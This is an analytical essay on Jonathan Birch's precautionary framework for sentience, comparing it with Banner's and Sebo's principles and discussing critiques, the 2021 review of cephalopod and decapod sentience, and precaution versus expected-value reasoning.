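In 1993 Britain's agriculture minister told MPs that he had invited the theologian Michael Banner to chair a committee on the ethics of new ways of breeding farm animals (UK Parliament, *animal breeding techniques*). The three principles named after Banner date from that decade. The first is that some harms to animals are wrong whatever the purpose. The second is that any other harm needs a justification and must be outweighed by the good that people can realistically hope for. The third is that people should keep even a justified harm as small as is reasonably possible.

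Banner's later advice on research animals follows much the same pattern. In the Animal Procedures Committee's *Report on Biotechnology* (2001), he and his colleagues recommended that the Home Office issue no licences to genetically modify animals for trivial purposes, such as duplicating a favourite pet. They also recommended refusing licences for work likely to cause animals severe or lasting distress, unless there was clear evidence that the researchers could deal with that distress humanely. For everything else, British law already required officials to weigh the likely benefits against the harm to the animals, and required researchers to cause no more suffering than their purpose needed.

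Government advisers on farming applied the weighing test to piglets' tails in 2009, according to a column from the Agricultural Policy Analysis Center. They thought a farmer could not justify cutting off tails just to keep a poor system of husbandry going, but might be justified if leaving the tails on would be worse for the pigs.

In an article about religious slaughter, the political philosopher Paula Casal proposed the narrower principle that it is wrong to kill animals painfully when a less painful method is available. Many Western countries require slaughterhouses to stun animals first but exempt Jewish and Muslim methods that cut the throat without stunning. *Multiculturalism and animal cruelty* (Bertram, 2004), a blog post on Casal's article, describes these methods as typically worse for the animal.

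Chad Flanders looked for agreement in legal history. He argued that the United States has had laws against cruelty to animals for so long that Americans should treat them as a fixed point in their reasoning. Federico Zuolo, who wrote a detailed study of animals in political liberalism, proposed that we should minimise animals' suffering in our dealings with them as much as reasonably possible.

None of these proposals rules out killing animals. FAWC, the official British advisory body on farm animal welfare, recorded why agreement on that is harder to reach. Many people think it obvious that a healthy animal with a good life is worse off if it is killed early. But many also think it loses very little, because it cannot imagine its future as humans can, and ask only that the killing be humane. So people who disagree about whether death is bad for a pig can still agree about how a slaughterhouse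 should kill it.

### Why Birch drops "reasonably possible"

Birch replaces "animal" with "sentient being", in case something other than an animal turns out to be sentient. He also drops the phrase "reasonably possible", because he thinks it is always reasonably possible to stop what you are doing. People could stop farming animals and experimenting on them, give up driving to spare the animals that cars hit, or all adopt Jainism. There is no consensus that we ought to live like this, so Birch concludes that there is no consensus that we ought to do as much as is reasonably possible.

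This objection works better against Zuolo's wording than Banner's. Banner asks people to keep a harm small only after its purpose has justified it, so researchers who have passed that test don't have to keep asking whether to close their laboratory. Zuolo might reply that it isn't *reasonable* to expect people to give up driving. But then his use of "reasonably" would depend on the reasons for driving, and it would be clearer to state them.

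Birch appeals to proportionality, which he thinks was implicit in Banner's principles all along. Steps are proportionate if they do enough to reduce the risk of suffering, given how strong the reasons for the activity are and how severe and prolonged the suffering might be. "Enough" is vague, but some cases are clear. For example, an owner who follows all the vet's advice about her sick cat is doing enough. For less obvious cases, Birch provides a set of tests later in his method.

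The result is his Framework Principle 1: "We ought, at minimum, to avoid causing gratuitous suffering to sentient beings", whether intentionally or through recklessness or negligence. He counts suffering as gratuitous if the activity causing it is indefensible, like torturing an animal for fun, in which case the only proportionate response is to stop. He also counts it as gratuitous if the activity is defensible, like farming or medical research, but the people doing it have not taken proportionate precautions.

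Under Birch's definition, an activity is defensible if at least one view in the zone of reasonable disagreement offers a strong reason for it, so pig farming could be defensible even if most views in the zone condemned it. Sebo reports Adenitire's worry that this sort of rule gives a veto to anyone with a reasonable view that favours existing practice. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that a farmer might claim to have met the definition's requirement for precautions by taking one proportionate step while ignoring a more effective one. They read Birch as requiring all such steps, or at least enough of them, which is surely what he means.

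### The same duty from different theories

Suppose a farmer docks his piglets' tails without pain relief, although it costs very little and he has some in the cupboard. Birch thinks people with any reasonable ethical view have grounds to object, but the grounds differ.

A utilitarian objects because the pain makes the world worse and the farmer gains almost nothing by causing it. Utilitarians can define "enough" exactly, as the point where another precaution would lose more welfare than it saved. They don't need to assume that the farmer owes the piglets anything. When they call pain relief a duty, they may just be stating the result of the calculation. They would also accept causing suffering for any purpose that produced enough good, such as a painful experiment that led to a cure.

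Someone who believes in animal rights thinks the farmer owes the piglets justice and shouldn't be raising them for meat at all. She can still agree that he should use the pain relief, because having no right to keep a pig also means having no right to hurt it needlessly. She will resist the other half of Birch's definition, which says the piglets' remaining pain is not gratuitous once the farmer has taken proportionate precautions. But she can keep her own view of what is proportionate on a pig farm, and she may think that closing the farm is. Birch says "at minimum" so that people like her can accept the principle without giving up their larger demands.

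Kant's view is harder to include because he thinks no one can wrong a pig. But he also thinks we owe it to ourselves to cultivate sympathy, and he worried about people like the farmer who ignores a pig's squealing to save a few minutes.

But Birch's principle also covers negligence, and his own criticisms of Kant make it doubtful that a Kantian can agree with him about negligence. The executive who emailed his farmers about the chickens may not have dulled his sympathy at all. Birch also considers people incapable of empathy. They have no sympathy to lose, so on Kant's view they seem to violate no duty even by torturing an animal. Birch makes both criticisms in his chapter on ethics, but two chapters later he counts Kant among the supporters of the duty.

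A Kantian can partly answer this by appealing to a duty to cultivate sympathy. An executive who never thinks about the chickens would be neglecting that duty, even if he becomes no more callous. This doesn't help with people who cannot feel empathy, but a law might not need to cover them separately. A legislature that wants citizens to develop their sympathy can forbid cruelty for everyone without checking who can feel sympathy. So a Kantian can more easily support Birch's principle as a public rule than as an individual duty, and Birch mainly needs the public rule.

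Virtue ethicists judge the farmer by the character he shows. Birch cites Simon Knutsson and Christian Munthe, who describe a virtue of precaution. A person who recklessly or negligently imposes risks on others lacks this virtue. Carruthers also appealed to character in 1992, but admitted that his view placed only a weak constraint on people. The executive could satisfy it by listening respectfully to animal advocates and then making the same decisions.

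Religious believers have a range of reasons for objecting to animal suffering. In one hadith (a report of Muhammad's words or deeds), Muhammad says that the worst shepherds are the ungentle ones, though Islam also permits eating meat. The Talmud leaves open whether the duty to prevent animal suffering is direct or, as Kant thought, indirect. Buddhists in the Tsum Valley of Nepal go much further than Birch's principle and have prohibited all killing of animals there for more than a century. The Christian theologian Andrew Linzey bases animals' rights on God's right that people treat his creatures lovingly. But Linzey gives a central place to creatures of flesh and blood, so his theory seems to offer nothing to a sentient being made of anything else. He could easily have accepted a principle about animals, but Birch may lose his support for the new cases by widening the principle to all sentient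 beings.

These people still disagree about whether the farmer has let down the piglets, himself, God or nobody in particular. They also disagree about what could excuse him, since some think no reason could justify hurting an animal and others would accept many reasons. But they agree that causing suffering needs a reason. This is a substantive agreement, even though "gratuitous" already means "without good reason". Someone who thought that hurting piglets needs no reason, just as smashing their own teacup needs none, would reject Birch's principle.

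### Causing suffering and failing to prevent it

Birch illustrates the consensus with the biblical example of someone who refuses to help unload an ox suffering under its burden. This is an odd choice, because Framework Principle 1 is only about causing suffering, and someone who refuses to help has failed to relieve the animal's suffering but didn't cause it. The example also differs from the verse from Exodus that Birch quotes earlier, in which the animal is a donkey and belongs to the person's enemy.

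Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that this wording is compatible with a moral distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Many deontologists (who think some acts are wrong no matter how much good they would do) accept this distinction, but orthodox utilitarians reject it. Sebo also observes that Birch mostly sets aside the possibility that we should help sentient beings as well as avoid harming them.

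As long as other reasonable people think that we owe strangers' animals no help, looking for overlap is supposed to exclude a duty to help, even though Exodus and the utilitarian both favour helping the donkey. The passer-by may still have acted wrongly, but to show it with this principle, Birch would need an example in which the owner had overloaded the donkey himself.

### Sebo's two premises

Sebo builds *The Moral Circle* on two premises of this kind. The first is that beings with both conscious feelings and conscious goals have moral standing. The second is that we should reduce and repair the harms we cause others where possible, and develop the character traits, relationships and social structures that help us do so.

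He lists the disputes that each premise leaves open. People who accept the first can still disagree about whether some beings have more moral status than others, and whether a bigger group counts for more than a smaller one. People who accept the second can still disagree about whether morality is mainly about promoting welfare, respecting rights, or cultivating virtue and caring relationships, and about whether we owe more to beings closer to us in time, space or biology.

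The first premise gives a sufficient condition for moral status, so we can use it to show that a being has moral status but not that a being lacks it. A full theory has to do both, and people disagree far more about which beings lack it. The table shows who has moral status according to four simple theories.

| | Only sentience counts | Only agency counts | All life counts | Only rationality counts |
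|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chimpanzee with feelings and goals | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Animal that feels but has no goals | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Robotic vacuum cleaner that feels nothing | No | Yes | No | No |
| Oak tree | No | No | Yes | No |

No two columns match, so at most one of these theories can be true. Yet people who hold the first three can all accept that a chimpanzee has moral status. They can agree on the sufficient condition without anyone changing their mind, whereas at least two of them would have to change their minds to agree on a full theory.

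The table also shows a drawback of this approach, since each theory we add to the group can only reduce the number of beings on which everyone agrees. If we include the Kantian in the last column, only the adult human remains.

Readers can easily mistake a sufficient condition for a full theory. Sebo's first premise doesn't cover an animal that feels but has no goals, so a reader who concludes from it that the animal doesn't matter has read "if" as "only if". People could misread Birch in the same way. His principle gives a sufficient condition for acting wrongly, so causing suffering that is not gratuitous in his sense may still be wrong, though the phrase "not gratuitous" makes it rather tempting to assume that it is permissible.

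Sebo's second premise also requires more than Birch's principle does. Harm is a broader idea than suffering, since someone who thinks that a pig loses out by dying young could count its painless death as a harm. Requiring repair goes further still. An orthodox Kantian can accept that the farmer should have used pain relief, but would find it hard to see what the farmer could now repair, since on the Kantian view he never wronged the piglets. Birch keeps his principle acceptable to the Kantian by not mentioning moral status. Sebo can argue directly about who matters because he is willing to start from premises that some reasonable people reject.

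### Does the consensus favour suffering?

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong call Birch's search for consensus admirable but argue that it implicitly gives priority to suffering. Consensus principles would be harder to build around autonomy, the traditions of a particular culture, civic virtue, one religion's commandments or living in harmony with the Dao. Birch says that people who care most about these things can be reasonable, but risks leaving out their concerns.

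For example, a religious slaughterer who kills animals without stunning them may care about their pain but care much more about obeying God. When Birch looks for what the slaughterer shares with a secular utilitarian, he finds only the concern about pain. His procedure treats their views alike by dropping whatever they don't share, but only the utilitarian keeps what she cares about most.

Birch can answer that the slaughterer's other concern matters later, in deciding what is proportionate. That depends partly on the reasons for an activity, and obeying a commandment is one such reason. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong themselves expect that measures which severely violate liberty or overturn old customs might be disproportionate. So religion and liberty still count in Birch's framework, but only as possible excuses for causing suffering.

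We could instead make freedom the default, which is how Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong read John Stuart Mill. Anyone who wanted to restrict it would have to show that someone would otherwise be harmed. Suppose there is suggestive evidence that fish feel pain when caught. We could be cautious about hurting fish and restrict fishing, or be cautious about taking away people's livelihoods and freedom and leave fishing alone until the evidence is stronger. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong see no reason always to prefer one kind of caution to the other.

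As far as Bertram knows, Jews and Muslims have no religious duty to eat meat, so by becoming vegetarians they could obey both their religion and a law requiring animals to be stunned before slaughter. If he is right, the conflict is smaller, because the law would not force anyone to break a commandment. But believers would still have to give up something that matters to them for the sake of something that matters to nearly everyone, and a believer could fairly ask why she should be the one to make the sacrifice.

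### Would it help to protect every reasonable view?

As a remedy, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that Framework Principle 1 could also forbid gratuitously violating the principles of *any* ethical view in the zone of reasonable disagreement. They think this is broadly in Birch's spirit, and point out that he already recognises the sanctity of all human life, sentient or not, as a reasonable concern in his chapter on fetuses and embryos.

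The amendment would clearly help in some cases. For example, a researcher might destroy human embryos for an experiment that would work just as well with other cells. An embryo at that stage cannot suffer, so Birch's principle does not apply. Under the amended principle she should use the other cells, because she can respect other people's belief in the sanctity of human life without hindering her work.

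It is hard to say when a violation is gratuitous. Suppose we use Birch's own test, on which an activity is defensible if any reasonable view gives a strong reason for it. Both sides in the slaughter dispute then pass, because the slaughterer has a religious reason to leave the animal unstunned and the legislator has a humane reason to require stunning. The amendment would not produce a contradiction here, but it wouldn't settle the dispute either. It would help only where someone had no good reason for what they did, as in the embryo case.

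Suppose instead that the people whose principle is at stake decide what counts as a good enough reason. Jain ascetics, who take care not to harm plants, could then call idly picking a flower gratuitous. Ecocentrists, biocentrists and every religion would have similar claims, some of which would conflict directly. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's amendment could then restrict liberty too much, a danger they describe when discussing Mill. He saw that his harm principle would do the same if Catholics could count other people's forms of worship as harming them.

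Another problem is how people would come to accept the amended principle. The utilitarian and the Kantian each have their own reason to avoid causing gratuitous suffering, but neither has such a reason to spare a flower. They could spare it out of respect for the Jain, as Carruthers asked people to respect the feelings of animal lovers, but then they would be accommodating a rule they think is mistaken. That may be a decent way to live together, but it isn't the kind of agreement Birch was looking for.

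Looking for other things that people already agree on would fit Birch's method better. They might agree that killing an animal for no reason is wrong. FAWC found disagreement about how much a farm animal loses by dying, but someone who thinks it loses only a little can still object to killing it for no reason. A utilitarian could object because the animal will miss out on future pleasures. Kant would have disapproved too, since he gives hunting for sport as an example of mistreating animals. Birch's principle, as it stands, doesn't cover a man who painlessly kills a healthy dog because he is bored.

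Banner's committee found another candidate principle. It recommended that the Home Office refuse licences for genetic modification intended to make animals permanently incapable of feeling, with a few exceptions for existing laboratory practices. Such an animal could not suffer, so the members must have been relying on some value other than preventing suffering. In his covering letter, Banner admitted that they had disagreed about some of the matters discussed, but said the Animal Procedures Committee as a whole had agreed on the recommendations.

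## Deciding how much evidence of sentience calls for action

A duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering doesn't help a cook who can't tell whether a crab can suffer. Birch therefore adds a second framework principle, which says that if a being is a sentience candidate, it is reckless or negligent to make decisions that risk making it suffer without considering which precautions would be proportionate. As worded, the principle only requires the cook to consider precautions. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that people can easily consider a question and then reject the obvious answer on shoddy grounds, so they take Birch to mean that the cook should think responsibly and act on what she concludes.

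### A question that officials can answer

British officials already reasoned in roughly this way in the 1990s. *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) describes how the government brought the common octopus under its law on animal experiments in 1993. The chairman of the Animal Procedures Committee had written that the evidence was too weak to conclude with any certainty that cephalopods can suffer, but he judged it good enough to give the octopus the benefit of the doubt.

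If nobody has agreed how good the evidence must be, each side can choose its own standard. *Refining the precautionary framework* (Birch, 2017) describes how this happened with crabs and lobsters. In 2005, a European panel advised that the evidence "clearly indicates" that such animals feel pain. Birch thinks this overstated what anyone knew at the time. In 2009, representatives of British bioscience replied that extensive studies had found no such evidence. There had been no extensive studies, and the most recent studies had found some evidence of pain. Birch doesn't blame either side, since animal welfare scientists naturally notice the risks to animals and researchers naturally notice the burdens of regulation. He wanted a public standard that both could accept in advance.

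Birch's 2017 standard was easy to check. One statistically significant experiment, showing one credible indicator of sentience from a published list, would be enough to give a whole order of animals legal protection. He excluded anecdotes, even from several good observers, because there is no objective way to show a hostile reader that an anecdote is reliable. Some commentators wanted at least two indicators. Another wanted the law to presume that every animal is sentient unless there is strong evidence that it isn't, but Birch replied that he had no clear idea what such evidence would look like. He conceded that a single indicator might sometimes call for urgent research instead of immediate protection.

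By 2024 he had turned that concession into a separate category, and had replaced the simple rule with definitions that require more judgement.

### Candidate, priority or neither

A system is a sentience candidate if there is evidence that meets two conditions. First, the evidence must imply a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore in policy decisions that affect the system. Second, it must be rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and to design and assess precautions.

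Condition (a) requires positive evidence, but that evidence need not show that the system is probably sentient. The condition also depends on what counts as irresponsible, so Birch calls candidature a "mixed" judgement, partly scientific and partly evaluative.

A shore crab meets both conditions. Crabs have receptors for harmful stimuli, tend their wounds and learn to avoid what harms them, so there is a realistic possibility that they feel pain. Researchers also know enough to say what might harm a crab and what might help it. For example, Birch and colleagues are highly confident that tearing off a crab's claws before returning it to the sea makes it suffer, and that crabs in storage need dark shelters and cool temperatures.

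The reason for including (b) in the definition is less obvious. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong observe that an omnipotent God would not meet (b), because we have little idea what could threaten God's welfare. They conclude that candidature is partly practical, because it depends on our having some workable idea of how to treat a being if it is sentient.

An investigation priority does not qualify as a sentience candidate, but further research could plausibly make it one, and human activity affects it in ways that might call for precautions if it were one. Penaeid shrimps, which people farm around the world, are an example. Scientists have barely studied them for signs of sentience, but studies of related crustaceans have found such signs, so further research could plausibly make penaeid shrimps candidates. Shrimp farmers commonly cut off the eyestalks of breeding females to make them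 breed sooner, which would certainly call for precautions if the shrimps can feel it. Birch also puts spiders, insect larvae, snails and other gastropods, and nematode worms in this category.

Some investigation priorities may be just as sentient as the candidates but less studied. Birch was tempted to loosen the definition of a candidate to include them. He decided against it because candidature is supposed to start a discussion about precautions, and with too little evidence people would be guessing at what might help. He wants them to gather the evidence urgently instead. That is reasonable if someone pays for the research, but in 2017 he had complained that officials used the weakness of the evidence on crabs and lobsters as an excuse to do nothing for years. To avoid a repeat, he proposes that companies should need a licence to farm an investigation priority, and should fund research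 into its welfare where necessary.

The body of a brain-dead patient is neither a sentience candidate nor an investigation priority. It fails the first condition for being a candidate because none of Birch's five positions allows for feeling without a brain. It fails condition (a) for an investigation priority because there is no realistic prospect of research showing that the body is sentient, though it meets condition (b) because transplant surgery affects it. Birch notes that when families challenge a decision to switch off life support, the serious disputes are about whether doctors have diagnosed brain death correctly.

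So an animal can fall short of candidature for lack of research, whereas a brain-dead body falls short because of what researchers already know.

### One chance in a thousand

Birch's definitions contain no numbers, but Sebo works with a threshold on which a being should get at least some moral consideration if it has at least a one in a thousand chance of mattering morally. His standard is wider than Birch's in another way, because a being might matter for some reason other than sentience.

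The two standards give the same result for crabs but can differ for spiders. Birch thinks the evidence on spiders is too thin to make them sentience candidates. But someone who thinks it quite possible that insects feel pain could hardly give spiders less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of feeling it, so spiders would pass Sebo's test.

Bacteria may pass Sebo's threshold too. Someone who thinks biopsychism is almost certainly false might still give a 1 percent chance to a version of it on which bacteria feel pleasure and pain. She must then give every bacterium at least a 1 percent chance of being sentient, ten times the threshold. Birch can exclude bacteria by asking what evidence supports the theory. A probability alone doesn't show whether it is based on experiments or was granted out of modesty.

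Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong report that Sebo leaves open whether microbes matter. They say he also finds it plausible that he is often permitted to neglect the risks to the microbes in his own body, but they cannot see what justifies this.

A numerical threshold still has advantages. Two people can both call a possibility "realistic" and mean different things, but if one says 1 percent and the other says one in a million, they can see how far apart they are. A numerical threshold also doesn't disadvantage animals that are unpopular with researchers. And it lets Sebo answer an objection from Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong. One of his chapters is called "If You Might Matter, We Should Assume You Do", and they object that a one in a trillion chance of harm is too small to justify assuming that the harm will occur. A threshold of one in a thousand wouldn't require anyone to make that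 assumption when the chance is so small.

A probability threshold for action is hard to apply because the probability that an animal is sentient is hard to estimate. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from records of earlier accidents, but nobody has a record of which animals turned out to be sentient. One person may put the chance at one in 500 and another at one in 2,000 only because they differ in temperament, yet a threshold between the two would include the animal on the first estimate and exclude it on the second.

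A fixed cut-off also fits badly with the usual reason for caring about small chances, which is that the harm might be very large. A one in ten thousand chance of harming a billion microbes falls below a threshold of one in a thousand. But it amounts to 100,000 expected victims, far more than a one in a thousand chance of harming a single crab, which meets the threshold. Sebo discusses this kind of argument as "Pascal's bugging", in which a huge number of microbes makes up for the tiny chance that they are sentient. If he ignores every chance below one in a thousand, he avoids the argument without showing what is wrong with it.

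### What the 2021 review counted

The 2021 review of cephalopods and decapods shows how a team can grade evidence of sentience without using a theory of consciousness or a single probability. Birch and colleagues started from seven criteria that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics had published in 1991 with vertebrates in mind. Some were too narrow for invertebrates. One criterion was having receptors for opioids, although an invertebrate might dampen pain with other chemicals. Others were too easy to satisfy. One was reacting to a painful stimulus much as a human would, but a person who touches a hot stove starts to pull her hand away before she feels any pain, so a similar reflex in a crab is very little evidence that it feels pain.

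The team replaced them with eight criteria:

1. The animal has nociceptors, which are receptors for harmful stimuli such as extreme heat or a cut.
2. It has brain regions that integrate information from different senses.
3. Nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Its own neurotransmitters, or drugs such as anaesthetics and painkillers, change its response to harm in the way we would expect if they were relieving pain.
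5. It trades off a threat against a reward, flexibly enough to suggest that its brain weighs them on a common scale.
6. It protects injuries flexibly, for example by guarding or rubbing a wound.
7. It learns to associate harmful stimuli with neutral ones, or learns new ways to avoid harm. Becoming more sensitive to a repeated stimulus doesn't count, because even jellyfish do that.
8. When injured it values painkillers, for example by learning to dose itself or by preferring a place where it can get them.

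No single criterion is conclusive, and the team warned that an animal could easily have nociceptors without being sentient. They rated their confidence that each group of animals met each criterion. "Very high" meant that plenty of good evidence left no reasonable doubt, "high" meant that they were convinced despite some doubt, and "medium" meant that they had concerns about the reliability of the evidence. The lower ratings meant that there was little or no good evidence either way, so they don't imply that the animals probably fail the criterion.

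They then counted the criteria that a group met with high or very high confidence. Seven or more amounted to very strong evidence of sentience, five or six to strong evidence, and three or four to substantial evidence.

| Group | Criteria met with high or very high confidence | Evidence of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | Very strong |
| True crabs | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | Strong |
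| Cuttlefish | 1, 2, 3, 7 | Substantial |
| Squid | 1, 2, 3, 7 | Substantial |
| Anomuran crabs, such as hermit crabs | 1, 2, 6 | Substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 1, 2, 4 | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | 1, 2 | Below substantial |
| Caridean shrimps | 1, 2 | Below substantial |
| Penaeid shrimps | 1 | Below substantial |
| Nautiluses | 1 | Below substantial |

Four of the ten groups fall below the lowest of these grades. (In her foreword, the psychologist Nicola Clayton says there is substantial evidence of sentience in caridean shrimps, but the team's own ratings don't support this.) The team still recommended that British animal welfare law treat all cephalopods and all decapods as sentient. They had found no case where they could be confident that a group failed a criterion. They also argued that the law already protects all vertebrates based on research on a few species,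 such as laboratory rats, and that it would be consistent to generalise about invertebrates too, within reason.

This is a fair argument about consistency, but it means the recommendation went further than the grades. Birch's later book is more cautious. It counts penaeid shrimps only as investigation priorities, and its list of candidates includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish but not nautiluses. The publicity also left out the differences between grades. LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021), which announced that the government would extend its bill, credited the review with "strong scientific evidence" for these animals, although the team had rated the evidence for lobsters one grade lower.

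The criteria may also deserve different weights. Clayton finds it convincing evidence of sentience when an injured animal values painkillers, but thinks an animal might be capable of simple associative learning without being sentient. She also wonders whether some criteria, such as the two about painkillers, tend to be met together, in which case counting both might exaggerate the evidence.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that trade-offs are good evidence of sentience, though they matter a great deal in Birch's book. In one experiment, hermit crabs weighed the voltage of a shock against the quality of the shell they would have to leave. Birch infers that the crab represents the value of what it stands to lose. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that a chess program weighs the loss of a bishop against a stronger position without feeling anything, and that people constantly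 make unconscious adjustments to stay upright while walking. The 2021 team had only medium confidence that anomuran crabs, which include hermit crabs, make trade-offs of the required kind, so this criterion did not count towards their grade.

### Would birds have passed?

In *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* (2025), Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues try to justify the threshold of five criteria out of eight, which they take to be the point at which the framework recommends precautions. Only octopuses and true crabs reached it in 2021, and Birch's team included the other groups by generalising.

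The threshold needs defending because beings that most people consider unconscious can meet several of the criteria. Rats whose brains have been cut off above the brainstem still protect themselves flexibly, and cats in the same condition can learn simple associations. Unconscious humans meet the first four criteria. The human example is a little unfair, since the review asked which kinds of animal can feel, and humans can. But it shows that a high score doesn't guarantee that an individual is feeling anything.

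Fischer and colleagues defend a threshold of five of the eight criteria by pointing to 1970, when the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to warm-blooded animals, including some birds. By their count, birds would have met only three criteria with high or very high confidence on the research available in 1969, which was mostly on pigeons. Nobody had yet tested whether birds make trade-offs or value painkillers when injured. If we think Congress was right to protect birds on that evidence, it is hard to call five criteria too low a threshold. By the same method, cockroaches, termites, flies and mosquitoes now meet six.

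Someone might object that we approve of protecting birds because they always seemed likely to be sentient, whatever the experiments showed. Fischer and colleagues reply that this was much less obvious in 1970, when behaviourism was still influential and many people thought consciousness required a neocortex or language. But their reply is about what people believed then, and the argument depends on what we approve of now. We know how the research on birds turned out, and it is hard to be sure we would approve of the same decision if the research had turned out the other way.

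The American law also excluded birds in farming and research, which would have been the most expensive to protect. So the example may show only that three criteria are enough for cheap protections. Fischer and colleagues accept that costlier precautions should require more evidence. They also distinguish legal protection from ordinary moral concern, which needs less evidence because nobody enforces it in court. They are more confident that we should take some care with insects than that the law should regard them as sentient.

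Fischer and colleagues suggest several refinements that might reduce false alarms without missing many more sentient animals. The framework currently gives an animal no points for a trait, whether researchers have looked for it and found it missing or have never looked. They would count a well-supported absence against the animal. They would also allow traits to have different weights. For example, valuing painkillers might be worth two points and associative learning one, with weak evidence earning a quarter of the points available. An animal with weak evidence for the first and robust evidence for the second would then score 1.5 out of 3. They admit that the exact figures would be somewhat arbitrary, but anyone could change them and see whether the recommendation changed.

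Finally, they suggest making better use of evolutionary relationships. Nobody has good data on nociceptors in fleas, so fleas would score very badly on the first criterion. But flies, their close relatives, have nociceptors, and the genes involved are ancient and widely shared, so fleas probably have some of them. Generalising across related species can also mislead. Most of the evidence about bees, wasps and ants comes from fairly large social species, but most species in that order are tiny solitary wasps.

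### Precaution and expected value

We calculate the expected value of a choice by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong use this to ask what is special about precaution. Suppose you can give up 1 unit of value to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000. The expected loss from that risk is 10 units, so giving up 1 is justified without a special principle of caution.

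Now suppose you can give up 10 units to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing 500. The expected loss from the risk is only 5, less than the 10 you would give up. If you still think you should give up the 10, you are giving extra weight to avoiding the worst outcome. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong consider only this kind of reasoning distinctively precautionary.

They are unsure which kind Birch has in mind. His opening story of Kate Bainbridge doesn't settle the question, because treating her pain would have been such a small burden compared with what she went through that an expected-value calculation would also favor it. A stricter principle might be needed if nobody could put even rough numbers on the chances or the harms, but rough ranges are enough in a case like hers. In *Justifying the precautionary principle with expected net-welfare maxim*, a commentary on Birch's 2017 proposal,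 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng sees no conflict between precaution and expected value. He thinks we should be more cautious where the benefits of caution are large compared with its drawbacks. If a measure to reduce suffering has almost no drawbacks, we should adopt it even for species that are very unlikely to be sentient.

On what Sebo calls the precautionary view, if a harm might occur, we should assume for practical purposes that it will. On the expected weight view, we multiply the harm by its probability. If a being has exactly a one in a thousand chance of mattering, its possible suffering counts a thousand times as heavily on the precautionary view as on the expected weight view. Sebo stays neutral between the two, so his threshold implies that such a being deserves some weight but leaves the amount almost completely open.

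Perhaps we need both precautionary and probabilistic reasoning, for different purposes. Adam Shriver, in *The Role of Neuroscience in Precise, Precautionary, and Probabilistic Accounts of Sentience*, recommends precautionary approaches for giving animals basic protections. That makes sense, because a law against boiling animals alive either covers lobsters or doesn't. But a charity dividing its budget between lobsters and chickens can take account of smaller differences in how likely each is to be sentient.

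### Is it worse to deny sentience wrongly?

Birch has an argument for leaning towards caution that doesn't depend on the stricter kind. People tend to do terrible harm when they treat sentient beings as if they felt nothing. Treating non-sentient beings as sentient may waste money and attention, but the harm is often less serious and easier to control.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that if this is only "often" true, the opposite may often be true as well. To show that it tends to be true, Birch would have to say how frequent and how severe each kind of mistake is, which depends on the science in dispute. They imagine a runaway trolley that will either destroy a colony of ten million ants or kill your neighbour. Even if we assumed ants are sentient, we wouldn't know whether the colony's suffering would be worse than your neighbour's. If you sacrifice your neighbour out of caution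 and the ants turn out to feel nothing, you have made a terrible mistake.

How likely sentience must be to justify a precaution depends on how bad each mistake would be. If wrongly denying sentience would be 100 times as bad as wrongly granting it, expected value favours the precaution whenever the chance of sentience is above 1 in 101, or just under 1 percent. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the chance would have to be above 50 percent, and if wrongly granting sentience were ten times as bad, above about 91 percent. The evidence we should ask for therefore depends on the precaution as well as the animal. The same evidence about crabs could justify changing how cooks kill them but be too weak to justify closing a fishery.

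Tomasz Żuradzki makes a similar point in his 2026 commentary, *The varieties of precaution*. He asks Birch to justify the priority on avoiding wrongful denial in a way that is more sensitive to the area in question, and to explain more fully why the framework recommends different things in different cases. In earlier work on laboratory models of the human brain, he argued that regulators should consider the consequences of both kinds of mistake.

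Birch's proposals vary in this way. He would give pain relief to any patient with a disorder of consciousness who shows what would be signs of pain in a conscious patient. For clusters of human brain cells, he would ban only the types that become sentience candidates, so that other research can continue. He wants discussions of pain relief for fetuses during abortion to give proper weight to women's voices. These differences seem sensible, but a general claim that wrongly denying sentience is worse than wrongly attributing it cannot explain them.

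Żuradzki also asks Birch to distinguish between forms of risk aversion, because they can lead to different policies. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, describes two. People averse to bad outcomes give special weight to avoiding the worst case, while people averse to making no difference want to be sure their actions improve on the status quo.

Suppose a donor can either relieve 50 units of human suffering for certain, or fund better conditions for shrimps. There is a 10 percent chance that the shrimps are sentient, in which case the money would relieve 1,000 units of suffering. The expected value is therefore 100 units for the shrimps and 50 for the humans. A cautious donor could choose either option, depending on what they most want to avoid. If it is the worst case, they have even more reason to help the shrimps, because the worst case is that the shrimps suffer and nobody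 helps them. A donor who most wants to avoid achieving nothing may choose the humans, because there is a 90 percent chance that money spent on the shrimps is wasted.

Hayley Clatterbuck and Fischer address this problem in *Navigating Uncertainty about Sentience* (*Ethics*, 2024). Rethink Priorities' *The risks and rewards of prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience* reports formal models of the same question, and the results follow the pattern we would expect from the donors. Expected value and aversion to the worst case both strongly favoured shrimps over humans, while aversion to inefficacy favoured humans. Chickens, which are very numerous and likely to be sentient, ranked above both shrimps and humans on all three approaches. The report adds that people who dislike acting on very uncertain probabilities might prefer to help animals whose sentience is better established, or to pay for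 more research on invertebrates, which is close to what Birch recommends for investigation priorities. It doesn't argue that any of these attitudes is the right one.

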